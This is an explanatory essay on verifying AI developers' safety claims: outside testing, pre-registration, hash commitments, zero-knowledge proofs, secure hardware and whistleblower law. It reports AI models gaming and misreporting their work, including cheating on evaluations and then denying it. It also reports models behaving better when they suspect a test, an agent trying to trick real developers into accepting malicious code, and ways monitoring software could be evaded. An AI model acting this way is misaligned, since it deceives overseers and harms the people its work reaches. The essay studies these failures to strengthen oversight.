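Wan and colleagues found that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all finished in the middle of the transparency index. They suggest that these companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but gain little from a high one. The other examples fit this explanation. A model card takes little work once the tests are finished, so bad publicity may be enough to make a company publish it. But a poor grade from a nonprofit won't outweigh the billions that a pause could cost.

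Public criticism can discourage precise promises. xAI's 50% limit exposed it to criticism that a company with a vaguer promise would have avoided. Critics can reduce this effect by also naming companies that have promised nothing anyone could check. Stelling and colleagues do something similar when they give lower scores for vague wording.

### Checking publication without checking truth

The developer that ran its test of harmful requests five times and published only the best result would do well in all these ratings. Wang and colleagues would give it the point for reporting safety evaluations, and Wan and colleagues would give it a point for disclosing its risk evaluation at release. Stelling and colleagues would look only at what its framework promised. The Future of Life Institute says it can't verify companies' claims and must assume their official reports are truthful.

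Raters can rarely tell whether a number is correct, mostly because they have only the documents and lack the test logs, the unreleased versions of the model and the right to question staff. The documents can show that a report is missing or late, that a company has changed its wording, or that two of its statements conflict.

A company could therefore improve its White House score by adding a sentence to its website. In the text of their study, Wang and colleagues credit only Anthropic with a programme to detect insider threats, because its security standard mentions one. The programme may well be excellent, but a company that falsely claimed to have one would have earned the same point, and a company that ran one without disclosing it would have earned none.

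Three of Wan and colleagues' indicators come closest to testing whether a developer's claims are true. A developer meets them by publishing the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat its tests of abilities, risks and safeguards. If the developer with five runs had done this, someone else could run the same requests and find a refusal rate well below 95%. But the developer would earn the point as soon as it published the material, even if no one tried to repeat the tests.

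## How can results be checked without taking the developer's word?

Someone who repeats a published test still depends on the developer for access to the right model. The developer can supply an earlier version, allow only a few days, or keep quiet about its own worse results. Some methods of checking leave outsiders trusting the developer about most of this, while others replace nearly all of that trust with mathematics. Three failures show how far each method goes:

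1. The developer ran a test and never mentioned it.
2. The model on sale differs from the one in the test.
3. The model suspects a test and behaves better than it otherwise would.

### Testing by governments and METR

Two government bodies test frontier models before release. One is the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) describes two years of its tests in areas such as cyber security, biology and safeguards. The other is the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Under its original name, the US AI Safety Institute, it signed voluntary testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. It then tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet jointly with the UK in 2024, and the model completed 36% of apprentice-level hacking tasks, according to FedScoop's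 *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*. After becoming CAISI, it tested GPT-5.3-Codex.

Taxpayers fund both institutes, and donations fund METR, a nonprofit. METR accepts no payment from developers, but they give it access to their models and let it use them for free, including for its own research. It depends on developers mainly for access. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on model evaluations since 2023, 12 of which METR wrote in partnership with the developer. The other three covered Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen, whose weights anyone can download. Without the developer's permission, an outsider can test a closed model only after release and only in the form that customers get. Unlike the EU's AI Office, neither METR nor the two institutes can demand more access.

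These testers largely choose their own tests, which makes it harder for a developer to prepare a model for them, but the developer still controls what the testers can see. In July 2026, AISI tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with the companies' safety filters switched off, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. In an earlier AISI study of whether models would sabotage safety research (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*), the researchers could read the full written reasoning of Anthropic's models but not of GPT-5, so they had less chance of noticing if GPT-5 had behaved well for the wrong reason.

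Outside testers usually have little time. Anthropic gave METR (2026) access to Claude Opus 5.5 for ten business days, enough for five tasks. A short test can show that a model is able to write a working attack, but it can't rule this out, because an attacker who spends ten weeks might succeed where the testers failed.

### What did outside tests find in 2026?

In June, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI supplied the final version, a "railfree" version without the usual guardrails, and the model's raw reasoning. METR wanted to measure the model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need.

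The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate therefore depended mostly on how it treated the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
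| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR didn't regard any of these as a robust measurement. It still agreed that the model fell short of OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, partly because of the long-term trend in AI abilities and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. So METR's outside confirmation relied to some extent on OpenAI's own figures.

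The problem extends beyond Sol. *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that AISI ran five leading models through 475 test runs each, and all five tried to cheat. When AISI asked the models afterwards, they admitted wrongdoing less than half the time. An outside score is therefore of little use unless the testers have read the record of what the model did to get it.

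Anthropic's policy treats a dramatic AI-driven acceleration of its own research as a threshold. In its system card for Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, Anthropic wrote that its internal measures did not show a sustained doubling in the pace of development attributable to AI, and that external testing was consistent with this. That testing included a ten-day test by METR, which had stated that it was not trying to verify compliance with any threshold. METR's test used five tasks, which can show a lot about what one model can do but rather little about how fast a whole company is moving.

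On 5 November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, after about 11 weeks of access to internal data and staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes its estimate that benchmark scores had been growing 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The part due to AI would then be about

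1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.72

or 1.4 to 2.4 across the interval if the 80% is right. The central estimate is below a doubling, so METR's numbers don't clearly contradict what Anthropic wrote in September. Yet Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks Anthropic has already crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold, as Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports. More data might narrow the interval, but it can't settle what "dramatic" means.

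In its system card for Haiku 5.5, Anthropic put the acceleration at 1.7 times. Infobae reports that METR's longer check produced a higher figure because it included models that Anthropic had not released. A test of public models would have missed this difference.

### Reviewing the developer's own evidence

A reviewer who reads the developer's case for safety and the records behind it can find bad arguments, which a new test score can't reveal. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR received an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. The reviewers assessed the evidence, the reasoning and the passages that Anthropic meant to withhold from the public.

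In May, METR (2026) published a more critical review. Anthropic had argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research and development was very low, based partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative, a mistake that readers of a summary would be unlikely to spot.

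A survey of only a few employees can miss disagreement among the staff. If a company asks 15 randomly chosen employees whether a model could replace a junior researcher, and all 15 answer no, the share of all staff who would answer yes could still be as high as 18% (at 95% confidence). Even a "no" from every employee wouldn't prove that the model couldn't do the job, since people are poor judges of how much AI helps them.

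METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the report. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model. A pass-or-fail audit would not have revealed that Anthropic was probably right about the risk but had not shown it in the report.

A reviewer has to trust the developer to hand over everything relevant. The developer that ran its test of harmful requests five times could give METR a flawless file on only the best run. A reviewer who checked the records of computing jobs would see all five runs and could ask about the other four, but would need the right to see those records and a reason to look.

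The public also has to trust the reviewer. Infobae reports that Anthropic removed from the November assessment most of the evidence METR had found most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this "makes it harder for others to check METR's work", but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others to accelerate too (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). His second reason is serious, but Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and readers had only METR's judgement that the missing evidence supported its conclusions.

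A reviewer can reduce this problem by stating how much the redactions matter. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR wrote that nothing it had left out was important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise. Such a statement is useful because it could turn out to be false, and it reveals nothing confidential to competitors.

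Reviews are also optional. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, may ask for an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports. It had not done so for the August 2026 report, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*.

### Evaluators inside the company

An evaluator who works inside a company depends less on what the company chooses to share. In one trial, a METR researcher spent weeks at Anthropic playing a misbehaving AI agent. METR (2026) reports that the researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitoring software with modest effort. But Anthropic would have caught the plan almost immediately if it had also been monitoring the researcher's notes and brainstorming. An AI agent's notes are easier to monitor than a person's, so METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to do the same.

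OpenAI tried something similar from 21 July to 11 August, starting on the day it announced that its models had attacked Hugging Face. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher, who could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. Neither a system card nor a test through OpenAI's public interface would have revealed that weakness.

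OpenAI still set the terms. Its staff accompanied the evaluators, who had to use OpenAI's devices on its premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI says it has repaired the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators haven't verified the repairs. Companies also worry that evaluators could carry secrets to rivals, which is understandable when the same few organisations visit all of them.

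Anthropic has since committed to embedded evaluators. McCandlish described them as separate from the November assessment, but thought the assessment illustrated why embedded evaluators were a good idea. METR also wants outsiders to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR thinks these outsiders should be able to run the models involved and analyse the training data. An investigator with only the final transcript can describe what an agent did, but may never learn what in its training led to that behaviour.

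"Independently assessed" can mean a ten-day assessment with five tasks or several weeks of work on the company's premises. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of AI companies, proposed a scale of assurance levels in January 2026 to show such differences. At the lowest level, auditors do a short review and rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, they verify the company's conduct continuously, using methods meant to work even if the company is trying to deceive them.

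The scale would be a useful addition to the White House accord, which calls for an outside auditor but doesn't specify how thorough the audit must be. A high level would be evidence of a thorough audit, not of a safe model, though companies might be tempted to advertise it as evidence of safety.

### Registering the plan before the test

Developers could also limit their freedom to choose among results. Suppose a model refuses each harmful request with a probability of 87%, and its developer runs a 100-request test several times and publishes the best run. By luck alone, the best of five runs will average about 91%, and the best of 20 about 93%. With 2,000 requests per run, the best of either five or 20 would average only about 88%. Picking the best run therefore gains little in large tests, but the developer can still change the prompts or filters between runs until it gets a result it likes.

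Medicine has dealt with this problem for decades. Since 2005, leading medical journals have required researchers to register clinical trials before enrolling patients, so that there is a record of a trial even if its results are disappointing. Selective reporting still happens, and some researchers change a trial's main measure after registering it, but others can detect the change by comparing the published paper with the registered plan.

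An AI developer might register this plan, which is invented:

> We will give Model 4.2 the 2,000 requests in file H, five times, at default settings. We will publish the average refusal rate over all five runs by 1 June. We will not release the model if the average is below 90%.

If the developer then published only one run, at 95%, anyone could point out that the other four were missing, or ask why if it published nothing. The plan also fixes the threshold before the developer knows whether the model will pass.

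The developer may not want to reveal so much in advance, because a plan can name an unannounced model or describe a dangerous test. The developer may also want to prove that a set of questions existed on a certain date without letting other companies train on them.

### A hash commitment, step by step

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. SHA-256, a widely used one, always produces 64 characters, and changing a single comma in the file gives a completely different 64. A developer can use it to fix a secret plan:

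1. It writes the plan and adds a long random number to the file.
2. It runs the file through SHA-256.
3. Before the test, it publishes the 64 characters in a dated public log that it can't edit.
4. It runs the test.
5. It publishes the results along with the original file, including the random number.
6. Anyone who wants to check runs the published file through SHA-256 and compares the two strings.

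In symbols, with r for the random number, the developer first publishes

h = SHA-256(r, plan)

and later reveals r and the plan. If the strings match, the developer hasn't changed the plan. To cheat, it would have to prepare two plans with the same hash, say one that promises the average and another that promises the best run. By the best general method, that would take about 2^128 attempts, far more than any computer could make.

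The random number keeps the plan secret. Without it, a competitor that knew the usual wording could guess the rest. With 100 possible thresholds and ten possible numbers of runs, there are only 1,000 possible plans, and a laptop could try them all in a fraction of a second.

The method proves that the plan existed by a certain date and hasn't changed since, but not that the developer followed it or reported the results honestly. A developer could also commit to five plans, with thresholds from 70% to 90%, and later reveal only the one whose threshold its model had met. The log should therefore number every commitment and name its author, and the rules should count any plan still sealed after the deadline as a failed test.

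It is harder to stop a developer from trying 20 tests privately and then registering only the 12 it expects to pass. The best defence is for someone else to set the list of tests, so that any omission is visible. The developer would then give up choosing its own tests, which is one of the main powers a self-set standard gives it.

### Proving a score without revealing the model

Even with registration, a developer could still invent the score. A zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else, could prevent this. The developer would prove that "the model whose weights have this hash, given these questions, produced answers that score 62%", and anyone could check the proof without seeing the weights.

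The developer would first publish a hash of the weights. An auditor would then choose the questions, and the developer would run the model and produce the proof along with the score. The hash has to come first because otherwise the developer could train a special version of the model to answer those questions. The auditor should also supply the random numbers that the model uses to choose its words, so that the developer can't generate each answer many times and keep the best.

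The drawback is that the developer has to turn every step of the model's arithmetic into equations and then prove that they all hold, which takes vastly more work than running the model. A model with N weights needs roughly 2N operations to produce each token, a piece of text about the size of a short word. To take invented figures, if a model uses a trillion weights for every token and proving takes 10,000 times as much work as running, the proof needs about 20 quadrillion operations per token, compared with 2 trillion to run the model.

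| Test | Tokens | Running the model | Proving the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 questions with long answers | 1 million | 2 × 10^18 operations | 2 × 10^22 operations |
| A large set of agent tasks | 1 billion | 2 × 10^21 operations | 2 × 10^25 operations |

At those rates, the proof for the short test would take 0.02% of the 10^26 operations at which SB 53 starts to apply, which a large developer could manage. The proof for the agent tasks would take 20%, and few companies would use that much computation to check one result.

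Spot checks could greatly reduce the number of transcripts a developer has to prove genuine. The developer commits to all of its transcripts, and the auditor then picks some at random for it to prove. As with the samples in the EU's model reports, 29 transcripts would probably be enough to expose a developer that had faked 10% of the answers, but here the auditor draws the sample instead of the company.

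Even a perfect proof covers only the calculation. It can't show that the questions were good, that the testers brought out the model's full ability, or that any human graders were fair. The developer can also run the test five times and prove only the best result.

### Audits in secure hardware

Some processors can run a program in a sealed area that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The processor calculates a hash of the program and the model, runs the test, and signs a statement, called an attestation, of which program ran on which model and the result. An outsider can check the signature against a key that the manufacturer vouches for.

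The auditor's questions and the developer's model weights both go into the sealed area, neither side sees what the other put in, and only the score comes out. This would suit tests on biological weapons, where the questions are dangerous and the model is valuable. The model also runs at close to its normal speed, so the method is practical for much larger models than zero-knowledge proofs are.

Relying on a secure processor's attestation means trusting the manufacturer and the physical security of the machine. In October 2025, researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which showed that someone with physical access to a server could use fairly cheap equipment to extract secret keys from Intel's and AMD's secure processors. With such a key, a developer could forge an attestation. This is a bigger concern for AI audits than for most uses of the technology, because the party under suspicion,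 the developer, usually owns or rents the machine. Running the test in a data centre that neither side controls would help, if the developer were willing to send its weights there.

### How the methods cope with the three failures

| Method | Test run and never mentioned | Different model on sale | Model suspects a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | Misses it, but gives the public a second result | Catches some changes if the testers repeat the test after release | Helps if the testers can read the model's reasoning |
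| Review of records | Catches it if the records include every run | Catches it if the records cover the release | Helps if the records include incidents from real use |
| Evaluators inside the company | Likely to catch it if they can see all computing jobs | Catches it while they are there | Helps, for the same reason as records |
| Registration, with or without a hash | Catches a registered test that disappears, but not a secret one | No | No |
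| Zero-knowledge proof | No | Only if answers to customers carry proofs too | No |
| Secure hardware | Only if all tests have to run on it | Only if customers' answers carry attestations too | No |

The second failure can happen without dishonesty, because outside testers often have to start before release, when the model is unfinished. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic gave the evaluator Apollo Research one early version on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January, according to a system card passage that Ivanov quotes. Any later training could have changed the model's behaviour for better or worse.

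The simplest check is to repeat the test on the public model. Suppose a model refused 95% of harmful requests before release and the public version refuses only 90%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that drop, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, the original test and the repeat each need about 435 requests. A university could afford this, but it would miss a change in anything the requests don't cover.

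Comparing hashes of a model's weights would catch any change to them, however small. People can already do this for models that anyone can download. With a closed model, each answer would have to come with an attestation of the weights that produced it. A developer could also loosen a filter or rewrite the model's standing instructions without changing the weights, so the hash would have to cover those too. But developers have good reasons to adjust filters often, and customers would soon learn to ignore a warning that appeared after every adjustment.

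### When the model suspects a test

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warned in February that models were more often telling tests apart from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December, reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

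This figure measures the model's suspicion that it is being tested, but doesn't establish that the suspicion changed how it acted. The figure would also matter less if the model had the same suspicion during ordinary work, because it then couldn't save its good behaviour for tests.

A worst case shows how much depends on this. Suppose a model suspects a test in a share a of actual tests and a share b of real tasks. It misbehaves at some rate m when it suspects nothing, and never when it is suspicious. Testers would observe misbehaviour at a rate of (1 − a)m, while the rate in real use would be (1 − b)m. With a at 96%, the test understates the problem by these factors:

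| Suspicion in real tasks (b) | Real misbehaviour compared with the test |
|---|---|
| 96% | The same |
| 50% | 12.5 times as frequent |
| 10% | 22.5 times as frequent |

If m, the rate of misbehaviour when the model does not suspect a test, were 10%, misbehaviour would appear in only 0.4% of test runs. Testers would need about 750 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, compared with 29 if the model never suspected a test.

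Real models are probably less calculating than that, but suspecting a test does seem to affect their behavior. In experiments, OpenAI's reasoning models covertly broke rules considerably more often when researchers removed thoughts about being tested from their reasoning. Apollo found no serious misalignment in the early versions of Opus 4.6 it tested, but the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo didn't think its results provided much evidence either way. The outside test therefore neither supported nor undermined Anthropic's claims.

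A model can also mistake reality for a test, and it may then behave worse because it thinks nobody can get hurt. During AISI's July exercise, a Mythos 5 agent reasoned that the website it was using was probably real. It still concluded that two real software developers were part of the exercise, and tried to trick them into accepting malicious code.

More realistic tests help by making it harder for models to tell when they are being tested. Souly and colleagues simulated an AI company's internal systems, with the model as a research assistant, and the models they tested did little better than chance at telling the simulation from real use. That is encouraging, but the newest of those models dated from late 2025. By December 2026, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems were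 weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

Cryptography cannot show whether a model behaves differently when it detects a test. If the model refuses every harmful request in a test, a zero-knowledge proof will correctly confirm those refusals, but not that the model would refuse outside the test. The model's behavior in real use, where there are fewer signs of a test, would be better evidence, but observing it requires access to the developer's internal logs.

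GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating reassured METR. The model misbehaved openly enough for OpenAI to notice and report it, so METR thought OpenAI would probably notice more dangerous tendencies too. If a later model cheats much less, it may have become more honest, or it may have learned to avoid detection. METR doesn't think evaluators could tell which from an ordinary pre-release test, because they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

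## What can employees and contracted evaluators disclose?

Readers of a system card can't see results that the developer left out, but the people who ran the tests can. In August 2026 Anthropic said in a public report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that the private version of the report was less certain. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR read the private version and calculated from Anthropic's figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

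The public sentence was accurate, since 1.97 is less than two, but "about two" would have been more informative. Readers learned of the difference only because Anthropic had shown METR the private report and agreed that METR could publish its own view. An employee who noticed the same difference would normally have had a duty to keep it confidential, unless a whistleblower law applied.

### From an unreported run to the Attorney General

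Suppose an engineer works for the developer that ran a set of harmful requests five times and published only the best result. She has seen the other four results.

She first needs to identify a law that the omission may have broken. If the requests were about chemical weapons, publishing only the best run may break SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If they were about abusive language, SB 53 probably doesn't apply, but the claim could still break the Unfair Competition Law. California's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of state or federal law to a government agency. She doesn't have to be right, but she does need reasonable cause to believe the law was broken.

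She can then tell a manager with authority over her, or go straight to the Attorney General, who runs a hotline for such reports. Her report would give the state a reason, which outsiders lack, to ask about those four runs. Including dates and file names would help, because the developer may not keep the logs for long. SB 53 requires developers to keep information they redact, but that wouldn't cover these logs, since a developer that never mentioned the four runs hasn't redacted anything.

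The Attorney General could subpoena the logs and sue. The public might still learn very little, because SB 53 exempts employees' reports made under its whistleblower provisions from the public records law. The Attorney General can pass these reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, and must publish an anonymised summary of them every year from 2027.

If the engineer reports a danger that breaks no law, the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene, and the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*.

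### Whom does SB 53 protect?

SB 53 adds protection for a "covered employee", meaning one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These employees can report a breach of SB 53, or a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" from a catastrophic risk even if nobody has broken the law. They may tell the Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem.

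It isn't clear how many people this covers. A narrow reading might include only part of the safety team, but the Institute for Law & AI notes that stolen model weights can count as a critical safety incident, so a broad reading might include anyone who works on information security. In *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, Ganz and Koch think the law places heavy demands on employees, but that the state could make up for some of its weaknesses by how it interprets the text.

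| Person | Reporting a breach of SB 53 to the Attorney General | Reporting a catastrophic danger that breaks no law | Telling the press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered employee | Protected | Protected | No express protection |
| Other employee | Protected by the older statute | Not protected by SB 53 | No express protection |
| Contractor | Not protected by either law | Not protected by SB 53 | No express protection |
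| Outside evaluator | Not protected by either law | Not protected by SB 53 | No express protection |

SB 53's high threshold for catastrophic risk could also discourage reports. The definition starts at more than 50 casualties, so an employee who thinks a model might help someone kill 40 people in one attack can't rely on the provision about danger. The Institute for Law & AI says that New York's general whistleblower law covers significant harm to even one person.

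SB 53 also requires large developers to let covered employees report problems anonymously inside the company. The developer must update the employee monthly on its investigation and share the reports quarterly with its officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses. This improves on OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which promises to investigate suspected violations but sets no such schedule. But if only three people ran a test, their managers could guess fairly easily who complained, and SB 53 doesn't expressly forbid them from trying to find out.

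An employee can use the channel if she believes in good faith that something is wrong, but SB 53 protects her from retaliation only if she has reasonable cause for that belief, which is a higher standard.

### Suing over retaliation

Unlike customers and advocacy groups, covered employees can sue under SB 53 if their employer punishes them for a protected report. Suppose the engineer reports the four runs in March and the developer fires her in April. She must show that her report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired her anyway for legitimate and independent reasons. This demanding standard helps an employee who can't see what her managers wrote about her.

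If she wins, the court can make the developer pay her legal fees. She can also ask for a temporary order, for example to get her job back while the case continues. The judge must consider whether the dismissal would discourage her colleagues from speaking up, and an appeal doesn't suspend the order.

Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* objects that the law lacks a proper set of remedies and sets no time limit for claims. The complaint about remedies seems too strong, since fees and injunctions are useful and the older Labor Code rules add other remedies. But the government's penalty for retaliation is very weak, at most $10,000 per violation, which is a hundredth of the maximum for breaking a safety framework.

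SB 53 also bans company policies and contracts that stop covered employees from making protected reports, so a confidentiality agreement can't keep the engineer from going to the Attorney General. The ban doesn't cover disclosures to a journalist or to METR. It may not cover disclosures to a member of Congress either, because the law protects reports to a "federal authority" but doesn't define the term.

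Contractors are the most important omission, because AI companies often hire them to attack models or run safety tests. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* reports that early drafts of the law included them. A contractor who works full-time for one developer might persuade a court that he is an employee, but relying on that would be a considerable risk.

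Since 2016, the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act has shielded individuals, including contractors, from trade secret claims if they reveal a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. A contractor could therefore tell the Attorney General about the four runs without being liable for revealing trade secrets, but the developer could still end his contract immediately.

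### European and federal protection

The EU's Whistleblower Directive protects far more people, including self-employed workers, shareholders, volunteers and the staff of contractors and suppliers. It also protects a whistleblower's colleagues and relatives who might suffer retaliation. The Institute for Law & AI thinks protecting relatives would matter in the San Francisco area, where both members of a couple often work in AI.

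The directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and the AI Office has an online channel for anonymous reports. People can also go public in some circumstances, for instance if the authorities failed to act on an earlier report or if the public is in imminent danger.

However, EU countries apply the directive through their own laws and courts. An engineer in San Francisco could send the AI Office a report about an American developer, but she might not be able to use European law to get her job back. California's protections cover breaches of state and federal law, not of the AI Act. If the omission broke both the AI Act and SB 53, she would be safer reporting it to California's Attorney General.

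Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. The bill would protect employees and contractors who report dangers or violations. CEB's *Where Whistleblower Protections Fit* (January 2026) described federal proposals as stalled.

Securities law may be more useful for now. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of listed companies, which now include Anthropic, if they report what they reasonably believe is fraud against shareholders. In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), the US Supreme Court extended this protection to employees of a listed company's contractors. It is doubtful whether an unpaid evaluator counts as a contractor. A misreported test would also have to matter to investors for the Act to apply.

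### Why did OpenAI dismiss three safety researchers?

In October 2026, OpenAI and three of its former researchers disagreed publicly about whether the company had punished them for working with outsiders. OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang on 1 October, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Balesni was working with other companies to keep models' written reasoning readable so that people could monitor it. Wang had helped organise a call to slow AI development.

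OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said its investigation had found a breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers described in their public letter. It said it does not dismiss people for raising concerns. It also told NPR that the three had broken policies more than once, and that their mishandling of information went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group (KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026)).

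The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI. Korbak wrote that the company told him it was firing him over how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). In the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Balesni says he believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety above its near-term corporate interests. The researchers' letter says he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

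The most detailed account is a Wall Street Journal article, republished by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. After a news story in September about Astra's design, OpenAI began looking for a leak. Its security staff asked the researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had used disappearing messages on Signal with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research. METR had hired Greenblatt to help with the Hugging Face investigation. He denies leaking anything to the press.

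OpenAI says it hadn't approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. Korbak says disappearing messages are a normal security precaution. Wang says OpenAI gave a different reason for dismissing her, that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says she had asked the company to remove her access nearly a year earlier, and that she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. OpenAI told the newspaper it had no problem with the access itself.

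If any of them sued under SB 53, their conversations with METR or Greenblatt probably wouldn't count as protected reports, whichever account is true, because the law doesn't list either as a recipient. Their internal warnings might count. Korbak says he had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think, and Balesni raised his proposal with a board member and a senior executive. A court would have to decide whether these were reports of a specific danger of catastrophe and whether they contributed to the dismissals. If the court found both, OpenAI would have to show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired the researchers anyway.

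The researchers also asked OpenAI to set out how its staff may work with outside safety groups, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations. Clear rules would help regardless of who is right about the dismissals, since Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties. Anthropic has told its employees to share information with METR except in certain categories, such as model architectures (the internal designs of its models).

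On 29 October, twenty House Democrats sent OpenAI 11 sets of questions about the dismissals and its security incidents, and asked it to promise not to fire people who share safety information. They also alleged, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, that two employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face attack that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives allegedly replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. The lawmakers said OpenAI hadn't mentioned these warnings when it answered an earlier letter in August. If their account is accurate, employees had reported the problem internally, but people outside the company didn't learn of it until much later.

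### What can outside evaluators publish?

An outside evaluator's right to speak depends mainly on its contract. Some developers have agreed to better terms than those in the safety frameworks that Stelling and colleagues rated. However, Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish.

Anthropic's terms for METR are the most generous. According to *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report carried by NDTV, six METR employees have company equipment, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may question these in public as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

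OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes Apollo Research's terms, under which OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, "but not simply because a finding is unfavorable". Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

| Evaluator | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Close to an employee's, except for customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Doesn't need approval, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
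| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological chapter of a risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, training records and staff, for four months | Two reports, with possible redactions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Selected models and alignment tests, for six weeks | Can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

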